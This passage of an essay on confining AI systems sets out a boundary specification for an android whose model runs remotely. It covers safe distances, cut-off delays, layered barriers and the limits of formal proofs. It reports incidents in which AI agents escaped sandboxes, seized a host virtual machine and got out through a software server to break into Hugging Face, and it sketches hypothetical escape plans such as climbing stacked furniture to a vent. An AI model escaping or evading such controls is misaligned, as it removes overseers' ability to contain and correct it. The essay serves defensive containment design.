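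The guidelines, which OpenAI wrote for itself, cover only reinforcement-learning training, so they would not apply to an android working in a hospital. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz does not know whether they would be enough, but thinks that fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead" of where they were. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but objects that they will not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

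### A specification for Case B

OpenAI's guidelines call for attacks on the perimeter, so the keepers need to know where it is. They can record it under seven headings. The table does so for a text-only AI on an isolated computer and for the android in Case B, whose model runs in a data centre and moves the body over a radio link. It assumes that the keepers have locked the body in a workshop and placed a mediator on the link to check everything that passes. The figures are illustrative.

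| Heading | Text-only AI | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| What is inside | Weights, running model, stored memory, computer and its power supply; no people | In the data centre: all of those, plus every service the model can use. In the workshop: the body, its battery and charger, any small model on board, the tools, and anyone who enters |
| Permitted crossings | Typed questions in; answers of up to 2,000 characters out, after review | Between the two places: camera images and joint readings one way, up to 50 rounds of motor commands a second the other way, all through the mediator. Out of the workshop: only objects that someone has inspected, and people who have agreed to report what they saw and heard |
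| Permitted physical effects | Light from the screen, heat and fan noise | Walking at up to 1 metre a second, lifting up to 2 kilograms, and handling objects on a list; motors off if anyone comes within 3 metres |
| Duration | Two hours, then a reset | Two hours, then the body sits down, a person disconnects the battery, and the keepers reset the model and tidy the room |
| Who may change the boundary | Two named people acting together, neither of whom talks to the AI | The same two, who must also approve repairs, new tools, software updates and any move to another room |
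| How keepers detect a breach | Monitors on the transcript and on network traffic | Those monitors, plus position sensors, a door alarm and a motor cut-off that needs neither the model nor the radio link |
| What the keepers assume | The computer is isolated, and the reviewer understands what he approves | The mediator works, the walls can take the android's hardest blow, visitors bring in no electronic devices, and the model has correct information about its body |

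A specification for a text-only AI would not cover a second location, a battery, a tool list, a speed limit or a safe distance. An engineer who copied it for the android and changed only the name would leave all of these unspecified. The omissions would be easy to overlook because the document would still look complete.

The second location matters most in Case B. Because the model and the body are in different places, the specification has to cover what the body does if the link between them drops. The keepers should choose a response, such as sitting down, and test it with the radio switched off. They should also decide whether to disconnect the battery afterward, since a seated android that still has power can get up again.

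People may forget that the android's cameras also carry information across the boundary. A text-only AI learns what its keepers type, but the android's model could also read a door code on a whiteboard or a name on a visitor's badge. Before each session, somebody would have to check the workshop from the android's height for anything legible.

### Distances and delays

The safe distance in the table comes from a short calculation. Suppose a person walks towards the android at 1.6 metres a second while it walks towards her at 1 metre a second. If the sensors and the cut-off together take half a second to stop the motors, the gap between them shrinks by

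(1.6 + 1.0) × 0.5 = 1.3 metres

Once its motors lose power, an android 1.7 metres tall may fall forwards and hit something 1.7 metres away. Adding the two distances gives 3 metres, provided that she stops when the android does and its arms are not stretched above its head. The distance could be shorter if the android could crouch before losing power, but the keepers would then depend on the software that makes it crouch.

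Detection times that would be good for software can be far too long for a robot body. OpenAI's response to the September breach took 18 minutes from start to human review, if the monitors used their full 15 minutes. An android that walked out of the building at 5 kilometres an hour would be 1.5 kilometres away by then. According to IT之家, OpenAI can also stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an instruction. In that time the android would walk about 49 metres, and stopping the model's output would not necessarily stop the body. The sensors in the workshop therefore have to trigger the cut-off without waiting for a person or the data centre.

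A person still has to examine what happened. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. An alert like that is useful against a slow plan, such as an android hiding one screw a day, but it comes too late to stop a punch.

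### Permissions that add up

Limits on single movements may not reveal a plan made up of permitted movements. Suppose the android is allowed to move chairs and climb onto a low step. It carries a chair to the wall, puts the step on the chair and climbs up to a ventilation opening. The mediator could approve every movement. OpenAI, writing about models that work on long tasks, recommends asking both whether each action is allowed and what outcome the actions are leading to.

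The android's keepers could forbid certain states of the room as well as listing permitted movements. They might require that nothing taller than 40 centimetres stands within a metre of a wall, which a camera can check without anyone having to guess the android's intentions. This rule would stop the plan with the chair, though it won't cover every plan. Anthropic's proposed standard for AI-operated equipment, the Model Hardware Standard, might make it easier to compare such rules between machines, but someone would still have to choose limits such as the 40 centimetres.

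The boundary can also move without anyone intending it. OpenAI observes that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a security gap. In the workshop, one person might replace a solid door with a glass one, and another might hang a screen in the corridor outside. The android could then read the screen, even though neither person had touched the android. The specification should therefore have an expiry date, and should expire early if the workshop changes.

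For the same reason, the AI must not be able to alter its own boundary. OpenAI's new network controls are supposed to stop a compromised program from altering its own. In Case B, the keepers should put the mediator, the door lock and the motor cut-off out of reach of both the model's network connection and the android's hands.

### Several boundaries, one inside another

If only one barrier confines an AI, a single failure ends the confinement, so keepers may want several. Alexey Turchin's *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021) proposes a multilevel box modelled on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, where engineers expect any one barrier to fail at some point and put others behind it.

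Layers also let us use all three definitions of the box without confusing them. In Case B, the mediator on the radio link controls information, the workshop walls provide a closed place, and a speed limiter in the body restricts what the android can do. Anyone making a safety argument can then name the layer it relies on. The cleaner's safety, for example, would depend on the speed limiter and the motor cut-off, not the walls.

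The benefit depends on whether the layers fail separately. Suppose each of three layers has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of some event that disables all three at once, such as a fault in a computer that they share. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

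or about 1 in 48. The shared computer has made the box roughly twenty times as likely to fail, although each layer may have passed its own inspection. OpenAI's software server was a shared component of this kind, since one flaw in it weakened many sandboxes. The independent figure is also optimistic for a capable AI, because an AI that has defeated one layer may have learned something about the next.

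Keepers of a layered box should count the failure of an inner layer as a breach even when the outer layers hold. When OpenAI's staff noticed agents exchanging messages in May, the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face, but they had already crossed a boundary the company had set between them. In the workshop, an android that gets past its speed limiter has not escaped, but the keepers should still end the session because the layer that protects the people in the room has failed.

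### What a proof can cover

Some parts of the specification are precise enough for a mathematical proof. Quinn Dougherty's confinement prototype (2025) is an attempt to apply formal specification to a boxed AI. The general method starts with a statement in logic of what a program must do, and a common way to write one is

{P} C {Q}

Here C is a program, and P and Q are conditions. Proving the statement means showing that if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

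Take the speed limiter in the android's shoulder. The model requests a turning speed *u*, and the limiter sends the motor a speed *v*. Suppose the hand is 0.7 metres from the shoulder and the keepers want it to move no faster than 0.5 metres a second when the arm turns at the shoulder. The turning speed must then be at most 0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.71 radians a second, where a radian is about 57 degrees. The limiter passes *u* on if it lies between −0.71 and 0.71 and otherwise sends the nearer of those two values. The statement to prove is

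{u is any number} limiter {−0.71 ≤ v ≤ 0.71}

The proof takes only a few lines, because *u* can only be too low, too high or within the range. Like the limit on the bench arm's elbow, it holds whatever command the model sends.

But *v* is a number in a computer, and the keepers care about the speed of a hand. If the android picks up a pole that extends 1.5 metres beyond its hand, the far end is 2.2 metres from the shoulder. At the same turning speed it moves at

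0.71 × 2.2 ≈ 1.6 metres a second

which is more than three times the intended limit. The proof is still correct. It contains nothing about poles, so it cannot rule this out. Nor does it cover a motor that overshoots, a worn gear, a wet floor, or a colleague who bumps into the android's elbow. If the android walks forward while swinging its arm, the speed of its body adds to that of its hand.

Engineers can extend the proof by adding a model of the arm that includes its length, mass and load. They then have to show that the model matches the real arm. They can measure how fast the hand moves, weigh the load and inspect the gears, but measurements have errors and gears wear out after the inspection. The keepers should list each of these physical claims as an assumption in the specification, with its evidence and the date of the next check. Where possible, they should add a sensor that cuts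 the power when a claim stops being true, such as one in the wrist that detects an unexpected load.

Proofs about software alone have a similar limit. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents gained control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. A proof that the sandbox worked might have exposed the flaw beforehand. But when one of those agents tried to reach the internet directly, the network controls blocked it, and it got out through the software server instead. To rule that out, the proof would have had to cover the server, which somebody would first have had to specify as part of the box.
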